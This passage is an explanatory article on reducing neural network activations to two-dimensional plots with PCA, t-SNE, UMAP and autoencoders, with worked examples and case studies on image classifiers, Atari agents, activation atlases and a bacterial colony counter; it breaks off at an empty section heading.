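# Unsupervised dimensionality reduction of neural activations for evaluating and debugging models

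## Hidden activations and the methods that reduce them to two dimensions

Unsupervised dimensionality reduction of neural activations lets researchers inspect a neural network by drawing its internal numbers as a scatterplot. A network turns every input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers, called activations, before producing its output. Researchers record these lists for many inputs and use an algorithm to compress each one to two or three coordinates. "Unsupervised" means that the algorithm is not given the correct answers (the labels), although people usually colour the points by label afterwards. Researchers use the plots to find faults in a model or its training data, and to compare different models or one model at different stages of training.

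A two-dimensional plot of activations can misplace the points, putting inputs with similar activations far apart or inputs with dissimilar activations close together. Even a plot that places the points accurately can reveal little about the model, because the network may not use the visible pattern.

### Layers, units and activation vectors

A neural network consists of units in successive layers. In a simple fully connected layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With the common "rectified linear" function, which replaces negative sums by zero, unit $j$ computes

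$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,a'_k\Big)$$

where $a'_k$ is the output of unit $k$ in the layer before, and training sets the weights $w_{jk}$ and the constant $b_j$. The result $a_j$ is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The activation vector of an input is the list of numbers that the units of one or more hidden layers produce for it. Activation space has one axis per unit, so each activation vector is a point in it.

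In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues trained a network of this type on handwritten digits. It takes in the 784 pixels of a small image and has four hidden layers of 1,000 units each, followed by ten output units, one per digit. They recorded the activations for 2,000 test images, so each hidden layer gives a table with $n = 2{,}000$ rows and $p = 1{,}000$ columns.

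Embedding this table means giving each row or each column two- or three-dimensional coordinates. Embedding the rows produces a map of inputs, in which two images lie close together if the layer responds to them similarly. Embedding the columns produces a map of units, for which Rauber and colleagues set the dissimilarity of two units to $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation of their activations over the inputs. Two units therefore count as close if their activations rise and fall together, or if one reliably rises when the other falls. Maps of inputs are more common, and "embedding" without further comment means a map of inputs.

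### What an evaluator looks for

Classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of test inputs they label correctly, but accuracy does not show whether the errors have anything in common. When Rauber and colleagues embedded the last hidden layer of a network with about 79 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs, most of the errors fell in one central region where the classes mixed. A table of which classes the model confuses would have shown part of this pattern, but it cannot show divisions within a class. In the same study, photographs of house numbers formed two clusters per digit, one for dark digits on a light background and one for light digits on a dark background, although the labels did not record this difference.

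It also helps to look for stray points. A point deep inside another class's cluster may come from an ambiguous image, a model error or an incorrect label. One of the two training images that the better house-number network misclassified had an incorrect label.

Raghu and Schmidt (2020) explain in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* that a network trained to predict something may also learn important attributes of the data, and that reducing the dimensionality of its hidden activations can reveal them. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a broad review by participants of a 2024 research seminar, compares embeddings to microscopes. They are good for noticing the unexpected, including wrong labels and duplicated samples, but anything found this way needs an independent test.

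### PCA: directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century and is the simplest reduction method. It subtracts the mean from every column of the table, then finds the direction in activation space along which the points vary most. Each later direction has the greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. A point's coordinates in the picture are its projections onto the first two directions.

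Take a layer with only two units and four inputs, with activation vectors $A=(0,0)$, $B=(1,0)$, $C=(0,2)$ and $D=(3,0)$. The mean is $(1,\,0.5)$. After subtracting it, the sums of squares and products form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose eigenvalues are 7 and 2. The first direction is $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$, and it carries $7/9$ of the variance, or 78 per cent. Reduced to this one axis, the four inputs sit at $-0.67$, $0.22$, $-1.57$ and $2.01$.

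No other linear map to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance than principal component analysis (PCA), or allows a more accurate reconstruction of the original points. But two components can still hold very little of the variance. They held 6.6 per cent for the 485,900 Simple English Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues embedded, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. Points that overlap in a plot of the first two components may be well apart along a later one. PCA can also prepare data for other methods. The experiments that introduced t-SNE first used it to reduce the data to 30 dimensions, which saved time and removed some noise.

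### t-SNE: matching neighbourhoods

PCA gives most weight to large distances. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which concentrates on keeping close neighbours close. The method converts distances into probabilities in both the original space and the two-dimensional plot, then moves the points in the plot until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

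The input affinity of point $j$ to point $i$ is the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour, if the chance of being picked fell off with distance along a bell curve centred on $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that gives each point that perplexity. The perplexity of point $i$ is $2^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of its affinities in bits. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours, so a point that splits its affinity equally among five others has a perplexity of 5. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range.

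In the PCA example, $B$, $C$ and $D$ lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from $A$. With $\sigma_A = 1$, the three exponentials are $e^{-0.5}=0.607$, $e^{-2}=0.135$ and $e^{-4.5}=0.011$. They add up to 0.753, so the affinity to $B$ is $0.607/0.753 = 0.806$. The table gives the affinities for this curve and two wider ones.

| Width $\sigma_A$ | Affinity to $B$ | Affinity to $C$ | Affinity to $D$ | Perplexity |
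|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.180 | 0.015 | 1.72 |
| 1.155 | 0.727 | 0.236 | 0.036 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.487 | 0.334 | 0.179 | 2.79 |

For a perplexity of 2, the search settles on the middle row. A perplexity of 2 suits these four points, but real data sets need far larger values. For the outlying point $D$, the same search ends at a width of about 1.33, which gives affinities of 0.755 to $B$, 0.185 to $A$ and 0.060 to $C$. $D$ is twice as far from its nearest neighbour as $A$ is from its own, yet both points give their nearest neighbours almost the same affinity. Much of $D$'s isolation is therefore lost before the algorithm places any points in two dimensions.

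The affinities are also asymmetric, since $p_{D|A}$ is only 0.036 and $p_{A|D}$ is 0.185. t-SNE makes them symmetric by setting $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. For $A$ and $D$ this is $(0.036+0.185)/8 = 0.028$. For $A$ and $B$, where the search yields $p_{A|B} = 0.768$, it is $(0.727+0.768)/8 = 0.187$. This rule guarantees that even a remote point has some influence on the result.

In the picture, where the points have positions $y_i$, a different curve converts distance into affinity:

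$$t_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{t_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}t_{kl}}$$

This curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, has much heavier tails than the bell curve. The heavier tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. A plane therefore has too little area for all the points at a moderate distance, and a method that also used the bell curve in the picture would squeeze them together in the middle. The heavier tails let the method place these points farther apart. The similarity of two points falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1 units under the bell curve $e^{-d^2}$ and 9.9 units under $1/(1+d^2)$.

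What remains is to choose the positions. t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\big(\log p_{ij}-\log q_{ij}\big)$$

The measure is asymmetric. Drawing two close neighbours far apart (large $p$, small $q$) raises it a lot, while drawing two distant points close together raises it only a little. Starting from a small random cloud, the algorithm moves each point step by step in the direction that lowers the measure. The points move as if joined by springs, with each pair attracting when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and repelling when $p_{ij}$ is smaller. The measure has many local minima, so runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) can produce different pictures. Distances in the picture also need caution, because *t-SNE Exaggerates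 Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE can distort them badly.

### UMAP: a neighbour graph under attraction and repulsion

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) has become about as popular as t-SNE. *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, derives it from topology but also describes it in plain computational terms, as two phases.

The first phase builds a graph. The algorithm links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. With $\rho_i$ for the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, the weight of the link from $i$ to $j$ is

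$$w_{i\to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm picks $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of a point's links add up to $\log_2 k$, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. As in t-SNE, each point therefore has its own distance scale. The algorithm combines a link's two directional weights by treating them as probabilities of independent events and taking the probability that at least one occurs, so weights of 0.6 and 0.5 become $0.6+0.5-0.3 = 0.8$.

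The second phase lays the graph out in the plane. It usually starts from a rough layout computed from eigenvectors of a matrix of the graph. The algorithm then goes through the links repeatedly, selecting each with a probability equal to its weight. For each selected link, it pulls one of the two points towards the other, then pushes the same point away from a few points picked at random from the whole data set. The steps shrink until the layout settles. The two settings that matter most to users are the number of neighbours, which sets the balance between fine detail and overall arrangement, and the minimum distance, which controls how tightly points may pack.

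The random pushes are a shortcut called negative sampling, and they explain much of how UMAP pictures look. *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) traces the difference between t-SNE and UMAP to repulsion, since the attractive term has the same form in both. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues point out in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) that the UMAP software applies only about $m/n$ of the repulsion in the original paper's formula, where $m$ is the number of random pushes per pull and $n$ is the number of points. With 60,000 points and five pushes per pull, the software applies about 1/12,000 of that repulsion.

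Damrich and colleagues also worked out how negative sampling changes the target. t-SNE divides the similarities it fits by their total, which in practice is between $50n$ and $100n$ for $n$ points. Negative sampling with $m$ pushes in effect fixes the total at $n(n-1)/2m$. For 60,000 points and five pushes, this is about 360 million instead of 3 to 6 million. Linked points must then move much closer together to reach the higher similarities required, so clusters tighten. To check this, the researchers built a version of the algorithm in which the user sets the total directly, and ran it on images of handwritten digits. At low values the clusters spread out and overlapped. As the value rose they became compact, and eventually they began to merge. With the total set to t-SNE's or UMAP's value, the program produced a picture very similar to that method's own.

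De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as two positions on one spectrum of attraction and repulsion, which is now the standard understanding. In their account, UMAP has the stronger attraction, and the other differences, such as the exact link weights, matter little. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP showed large, clearly separate topics, while t-SNE showed smaller groups such as individual countries. The tightness of a cluster therefore depends partly on the choice of method, and tight clusters in a UMAP plot are weak evidence of tight clusters in activation space.

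*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that UMAP's objective under negative sampling is equivalent to spectral clustering, an older technique that groups the points of a graph using eigenvectors. This equivalence helps explain why the starting layout matters so much. Although the objectives are equivalent, two-dimensional pictures from UMAP and from eigenvectors alone can still look quite different. On a data set of mouse brain cells in the 2025 review, the eigenvector method collapsed the major classes almost to single points, while UMAP showed around a dozen separate families.

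Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) and PHATE are also often used on activations. MDS reproduces all pairwise distances, large and small, as closely as possible. Rauber and colleagues used it for their map of units because they cared about the overall arrangement. PHATE compares points by where short random walks from each one lead on the neighbour graph, then applies MDS to the resulting distances. PHATE suits data that vary continuously, such as cells at successive stages of development.

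### Autoencoders and explicit encoders

An autoencoder is itself a neural network, which researchers train to reproduce its input. Applied to activations, it has an encoder $f$ that takes an activation vector of, say, 1,000 numbers through layers that end in a bottleneck of two units. A decoder $g$ then expands those two numbers to 1,000 again. Training adjusts both halves to lower the reconstruction error

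$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - g(f(x_i))\|^2$$

The decoder receives only the two numbers in the bottleneck, so training pushes them to encode the information that most helps reconstruct the vector. These numbers are the coordinates of the embedding. If the encoder and decoder were both linear, the autoencoder could not achieve a lower reconstruction error than PCA, which has the lowest error of any linear map to two dimensions. Non-linear layers let an autoencoder fit curved structure. However, the reconstruction loss has no term for neighbours or distances, so a strongly non-linear encoder can stretch one region of activation space and compress another.

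PCA and autoencoders both supply an explicit encoder, a fixed function that places new activation vectors in an existing embedding without recomputing it. In the PCA example, subtracting the mean from a fifth input's activations $(2,1)$ gives $(1,\,0.5)$, which projects to $(2\cdot 1 - 0.5)/\sqrt5 = 0.67$ on the first axis. An autoencoder places a new vector by running $f$ once. In their standard forms, t-SNE and UMAP optimise the positions of one particular set of points and do not produce such a function.

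| Method | Target of the optimisation | Explicit encoder |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance kept, or linear reconstruction error | Yes, linear |
| Metric MDS | All pairwise distances | No |
| PHATE | Distances from random walks on the neighbour graph | No |
| t-SNE | Near neighbours | No |
| UMAP | Near neighbours | No |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Yes, non-linear |

An explicit encoder makes it easier to compare plots, because an evaluator can use it to place new inputs, or corrupted copies of old ones, on the same plot. A shift in position then reflects a shift in the activations. If a method has no encoder, the evaluator has to embed the old and new points together or align two separate plots.

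Training a neural network on the t-SNE or UMAP objective gives the method an encoder. The network outputs the positions, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights instead of adjusting the positions directly. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested this as future work in 2008. It is awkward for t-SNE because the denominator of $q_{ij}$ sums over all pairs of points. Van der Maaten's 2009 version therefore splits the data into large batches, for instance of 5,000 points, and treats each separately, which loses the relations between batches. UMAP has no such sum. In *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020) note that a network could in principle learn UMAP from one link at a time. They report embeddings of similar quality to ordinary UMAP, and they also combine the UMAP objective with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder.

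### Neighbourhood hit and silhouette score

Researchers often want a number to accompany the plot. The two most common metrics measure how well the classes separate, using labels that the reduction did not.

Neighbourhood hit is the share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding that belong to the point's class, averaged over all points. Rauber and colleagues used $k = 6$. Suppose an embedding has only one axis, with two cats at 0 and 1 and two dogs at 3 and 6, and let $k = 1$. The cats are each other's nearest neighbours. The dog at 6 is closest to the other dog, but the dog at 3 is closest to a cat. Three of the four points have a nearest neighbour of their own class, so the neighbourhood hit is 0.75. With ten equally common classes, randomly scattered points would score about 0.1.

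The silhouette score works with distances. For point $i$, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the whole embedding is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, with high values for clusters that are far apart relative to their width. A point that is alone in its cluster counts as 0. In the same example, with the classes as clusters, the cat at 0 has $a = 1$ and $b = (3+6)/2 = 4.5$, which gives 0.78. The cat at 1 gets 0.71 and the dog at 6 gets 0.45. The dog at 3 has $a = 3$ and $b = 2.5$, so its score is −0.17. The average is 0.44.

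If the last dog moves from 6 to 30, the neighbourhood hit stays at 0.75, because no point's nearest neighbour has changed, but the silhouette score drops to 0.26. A silhouette score on a t-SNE or UMAP picture therefore depends on distances that the two methods do not preserve. Both scores are also easy to compute on the activation vectors themselves, and comparing those values with the ones from the picture is a quick check on whether the reduction created the separation.

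Checking how faithful a picture is to activation space requires other measures. de Bodt and colleagues count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space are also among its ten nearest in the picture, and they correlate distances in the original space with distances in the picture. On their four data sets, t-SNE kept the most neighbours, and PCA and MDS reproduced the distances best. Neighbourhood hit cannot replace either measure, because it would stay the same if all the points of one class swapped places at random among themselves.

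## What embeddings of single trained networks have shown

In the early 2010s, papers on neural networks mostly used embeddings of activations as illustrations, with well-separated colours as a sign that a network had learned useful features. Rauber and colleagues asked whether a designer could learn anything new from such plots. They trained two kinds of network on three standard collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). One was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The other was convolutional, meaning that each early unit receives only a small window of the image and the same weights apply at every position, and its last hidden layer has 512 units.

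For each collection, they ran t-SNE with default settings on the activations of 2,000 test images and scored the result by neighbourhood hit with $k = 6$.

### Trained and untrained networks

| Images | What t-SNE received | Neighbourhood hit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78 |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 98.36 |
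| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94 |
| SVHN | Fully connected, first hidden layer, trained | 52.78 |
| SVHN | Fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | 67 |
| SVHN | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 85.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | 53.43 |

An untrained network, whose weights are still random, scored only about five points lower than the raw pixels at separating the handwritten digits, a much smaller gap than the researchers had expected. This is probably because a layer with random weights still turns similar images into similar activation vectors, so classes that are distinct as pixels stay distinct. Training added about 15 points to the untrained network's score, but someone who saw only the plot of the trained network could easily credit training with all of the separation. For the house numbers, training does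 account for most of the separation, since the untrained network scored not far above a random scatter. An embedding of the same network before training is easy to make, and without it a plot of neat clusters is hard to interpret.

Among the networks trained on house numbers, neighbourhood hit and accuracy rose together. The fully connected network classified 77.4 per cent of the test images correctly and the convolutional one 93.8 per cent. This relationship did not hold across datasets. The convolutional network for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 78.7 per cent on the plotted images, slightly better than the fully connected network on house numbers, yet its neighbourhood hit was almost 14 points lower. Rauber and colleagues take clear separation in the plot to imply an easy classification task, but warn that poor separation does not imply a hard one. The output layer can separate classes that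 overlap in the plot because it uses all 512 activations rather than the plot's two coordinates.

They also embedded training images and compared them with the test images. For the convolutional network on house numbers, the neighbourhood hit was 93.83 per cent on training images and 85.02 per cent on test images. A large gap between the two can be a sign that the network has overfitted, although comparing training and test accuracy shows this more directly.

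### Stray points

Points that lay among another class were often images that people would also find hard to classify. One handwritten 3 lay beside the cluster of 5s, and the network had classified it as a 5. A photograph of a car lay among the trucks and looked much like them. In the house-number images, a 9 lay near a cluster of dark 2s on light backgrounds. A dark border to the right of the 9 could be mistaken for part of a badly formed 2, so knowing what the cluster contained helped explain the error.

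Two training images of the digit 7 were more puzzling because the convolutional network classified them correctly, but their points lay next to those of the 1s, which they resembled. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the output layer may have learned to classify these two images correctly despite a poor representation of them, in which case the network might fail on similar 7s. They did not test this, and they caution against drawing conclusions from a few points. A new t-SNE run from different starting positions may not show the same stray points. They advise measuring how well an embedding preserves the original neighbourhoods, both overall and around the points of interest, and discarding the parts that preserve them poorly.

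### Light digits, dark digits

Each house-number class had split into light digits and dark digits, which led to the study's one design change. If the networks represented the two kinds of image differently, removing the difference beforehand might make the task easier. The researchers therefore blurred each image slightly, converted it to greyscale and applied the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. The edge of a digit then comes out bright whether the digit is lighter or darker than its background.

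They retrained both networks on the processed images, with the same architectures. The fully connected network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, or 1,030 more correct classifications on the 26,000 test images. The convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.65 points, or 169 images. In the new embeddings, each digit no longer formed two clusters, and the neighbourhood hits rose by 9.06 and 1.43 points, respectively.

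Accuracy on test images does not depend on t-SNE, so it provided an independent check. However, it tested whether the fix worked more than whether the explanation was right, because the Sobel step also removes colour and evens out the lighting, and either may have contributed to the gain. Other researchers already knew that normalising local contrast sometimes helps on these images, though nobody had connected this with light and dark digits.

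The convolutional network showed the split between light and dark digits most clearly but gained least from its removal. Rauber and colleagues point out that a network with 94 per cent accuracy has less room to improve, and that convolutional layers can already do something similar to the Sobel step. On their project page, they describe the distinction between light and dark digits as clearly useless to learn. For the convolutional network, learning it may also have been nearly harmless, so a conspicuous pattern in an embedding may do little harm to accuracy.

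### Points in motion, and maps of units

Rauber and colleagues followed a network through training by taking six snapshots of its last hidden layer, from the untrained network to the hundredth pass through the training data. They embedded all 12,000 activation vectors together. Separate embeddings would have moved the clusters for reasons unrelated to the network. They then joined each image's points with a line. For handwritten digits, the points from early snapshots were in the centre of the plot, and those from later snapshots spread outward into classes.

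Rauber and colleagues embedded the first hidden layer of one network and used that layout as the starting position for all four layers. They did not embed the layers jointly because a joint embedding needs vectors from the same activation space. The digit clusters were already well formed in the first layer and mostly became tighter in later layers. On the project page, they also advise designers to train more on 4s, which separated less well than other digits in the training plot. They do not report trying this.

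On their map of the last hidden layer of the convolutional network for handwritten digits, Rauber and colleagues also coloured each unit by how well its activation distinguishes 8s from other digits. The units that did this well were scattered over the map before training but close together afterwards. For the house numbers, they coloured each unit by the digit it distinguishes best, and the units formed fairly compact groups.

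One unit, number 460, belonged to the group for the digit 3. When Rauber and colleagues coloured the map of images by this unit's activation, the high values fell mostly on one of the two clusters of 3s, the one with light backgrounds. An exception was a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3. Together, the two kinds of map narrowed the unit's apparent role from "3" to "3 on a light background". This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not switch the unit off to see whether the network then missed these 3s.

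### Game-playing agents

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to play a video game from screen images and the rewards it receives. For each state of the game, it estimates the value of every possible action, meaning the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The final score measures how well the agent plays but does not show where it goes wrong.

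In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked for weaknesses in agents trained on the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and then applied t-SNE. A three-dimensional version of the plot had arrows from each state to the next. Clicking on a point showed the game image and a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the value estimate is most sensitive. They could also colour the points by quantities computed from the game images, such as the ball's position.

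In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball above the wall. Three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and it stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was complete. Another cluster came from a bug in the emulator, the software that runs the game, which sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent valued these states as highly as those with a finished tunnel. Colouring the points by time exposed a weakness in the agent. When few bricks were left, it kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced along a fixed path without hitting any bricks.

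Seaquest is harder for a DQN. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. The agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Its activations separated states with and without a diver on board, but its value estimates did not rise when a diver was on board or within reach. The agent never held more than two divers and never entered the bottom third of the screen. In some states it shot at divers as if they were enemies.

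Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to the rewards. The player gets a reward immediately for shooting an enemy, but gets one for divers only after collecting six and bringing them to the surface. Training also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed most of the bonus for the divers. The same clipping would explain why the agent in Pacman gave low values to states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points.

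It is hard to say how much of this came from the embedding. Recording the submarine's depth would have shown that it never went to the bottom, and game images and saliency maps revealed the shooting of divers. The embedding was most useful for faults that nobody would have thought to check for. The states affected by the emulator bug formed a separate cluster, so the researchers could find them without knowing that the bug existed.

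Two further findings led Zahavy and colleagues to propose fixes, which they did not test. A DQN takes several successive frames as input, and at the start of a game the standard procedure fills in the missing earlier frames with zeros. In the embeddings, these initial states lay in small, separate zones and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suggest repeating the first frame instead. The second finding, which came from saliency maps alone, was that the value estimates depended on the pixels that display the score. In Breakout, the second screen differs from the first only in the score, so this dependence might explain why agents got stuck at around 450 of the 896 possible points. They suggest hiding the score during training.

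It does include a test of whether the clusters are related to performance. The researchers grouped the states automatically, using the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate, and described each game as a series of transitions among 15 to 25 clusters. From 100 games, they identified which transitions were typical of the best and worst games. In 60 other games, they "ejected" the agent once its transitions looked more like those of the worst games. The average reward in games without an ejection was higher than the average across all 60 by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman.

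So the moves between clusters helped predict which games would go badly. The comparison leaves out the ejected games, which nobody took over, so the percentages don't measure improvements in play. They also don't isolate the contribution of t-SNE. Zahavy and colleagues tried clustering the activations without it too, and preferred the t-SNE version because it was fast and gave "nice results", but they give no figures for the comparison.

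Plots of this kind became common in research on game-playing agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) presents software, including a t-SNE tool, for studying many trained agents. The paper notes that such plots usually embed the activations of one agent, and that it is unclear how to extend them to several.

### Activation atlases

A scatterplot of a million points is hard to read, and clicking through the images behind them takes too long. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) replaces the points with pictures of what the activations represent. It uses InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into everyday categories, and builds each atlas in four steps.

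1. They ran one million training photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each, since a convolutional layer produces a vector for every patch of an image. A vector has, for example, 512 numbers.
2. They used UMAP to reduce the vectors to two dimensions.
3. They laid a grid over the embedding and averaged the original activation vectors in each cell.
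4. For each average, they started from an arbitrary image and adjusted its pixels until the network's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the average.

The result is a map of small synthetic images. In a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner and shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground and water. Each cell also has a label with the class that its activations most support. If $h$ is an activation vector and $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, the support is approximately

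$$h \cdot \nabla_h s_c$$

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which increasing it would raise the score, and adds up the results. In a middle layer the activations that supported "fireboat" lay in separate regions, with windows, cranes and water. The region with windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

To find faults, Carter and colleagues compared pairs of classes that are easy to confuse. They plotted activations with one axis showing the difference in support for the two classes, and used t-SNE only on the other axis, to place similar activations near each other. In the plot for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side included a round, shiny, metallic feature that supported "steam locomotive" most strongly. They concluded that the network was using its locomotive features to recognise air tanks. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", a feature on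 the shark side responded to a shark's teeth and pink mouth but also to the red stitching of a baseball. In the plot for "frying pan" and "wok", noodles counted in favour of "wok".

They tested these ideas on the network's output. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The researchers then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs. About two in five changed to the intended class, and about one in two did when the researchers used the best of the four corners and the most effective size. They used patches of random noise as a control, because any patch might change the answer by covering part of the animal.

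This is the most direct check of a fault among the studies of this period. It does not need UMAP or t-SNE, and its result could have clearly contradicted the claim that these features mislead the network. The result supports that claim, but only for one model and for comparisons that the researchers selected. Dimensionality reduction was only partly responsible for the discovery. It put similar images side by side so that a person could scan them, but the axis that separated whales from sharks was the difference in support, and the synthetic images made the stitching visible.

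Carter and colleagues list weaknesses that come from the reduction itself. The atlas can change a lot with the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and averaging over grid cells of a badly chosen size can hide important features. Vectors in one cell are close in the embedding but not necessarily in activation space, so their average may represent nothing that the network produces. Clustering the activation vectors directly would avoid this, but the researchers found the resulting images less interpretable. A smooth path across the atlas, such as the one from a single fruit to a heap of fruit, may not be smooth in activation space. Atlases of two slightly different models cannot be compared, and even in two layers of the same model, similar features appear in unrelated places.

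In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made activation atlases for a model that classifies microscope images of tissue. They took activations from the 14th of its 24 layers, arranged them with t-SNE and asked four pathologists to label the synthetic images. They measured the pathologists' agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.58 for nine types of tissue, compared with 0.75 on real images. It was 0.82 for broad groups of cancer but only 0.11 for finer subclasses. The subclasses also overlapped in the atlas, and experts had trouble telling them apart on real images too.

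The pathologists' agreement is a check on whether the synthetic images are legible. Gustav and colleagues state that it does not validate the model, and that the images do not faithfully reconstruct how the model decides. All four experts could agree on a set of images that still leaves out whatever the model relies on.

### A bacterial colony counter

In 2026 embeddings of a trained network's activations are routine in applied work, often as one figure among several. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026) made theirs more central in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*. They studied MicrobiaNet, a convolutional network that counts bacterial colonies on a laboratory plate. It sorts cropped images of each clump into seven classes: one to six colonies, or none if the object is dust or a bubble. The plate's count is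 the sum of these numbers.

MicrobiaNet is poor at counting the colonies in clumps of three or more. Its developers had suspected that the cause was the training data, in which half of the images show a single colony and only about 3 per cent show five. Zheng and colleagues considered another explanation, that clumps of three to six colonies look too similar. They applied PCA and t-SNE to the outputs of the network's final layer, which produces the class scores. Images of single colonies, pairs and dust formed distinct clusters, while images of three to six colonies nearly merged into one. The outputs of the second-to-last layer showed the same pattern.

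A table of the network's errors had already shown that most of its mistakes were between neighbouring counts. An embedding of the final layer adds little to such a table, because that layer's class scores determine the errors. An embedding of the hidden layer is more informative, because the overlap there suggests that the difficulty arises before the final step.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the network on a balanced data set, which they made by discarding images until every class had as many images as the smallest one. The table compares the F1 scores of one baseline network and one balanced network on the same validation images. A class's F1 score combines the share of its images that the network identifies correctly with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct.

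| Colonies in the image | F1, original data | F1, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| One | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Two | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Three | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Four | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Five | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Six | 0.63 | 0.52 |

With balanced classes, the overall F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76, averaged over several runs, and the four classes still overlapped in the embedding. Zheng and colleagues conclude that imbalance plays only a limited role. But balancing also cut the training set from 17,050 images to 3,997, and the loss of data could have hidden a benefit from balance. They briefly mention better evidence that loss functions designed for unbalanced data, which keep every image, did not measurably improve the counting either.

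Zheng and colleagues also merged the four overlapping classes into a single class for three or more colonies and retrained the network. The F1 score was 0.92, but merging the original network's answers without retraining already gave 0.91. The merger therefore made the labels fit what the network could already distinguish, and retraining added almost nothing. The merged class is also of limited use to a laboratory, which needs a colony count. For future work, they recommend models that deal explicitly with visual similarity, or methods that estimate the density of colonies across an image and add it up, instead of more effort on balancing the classes.

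### A filter for telescope detections

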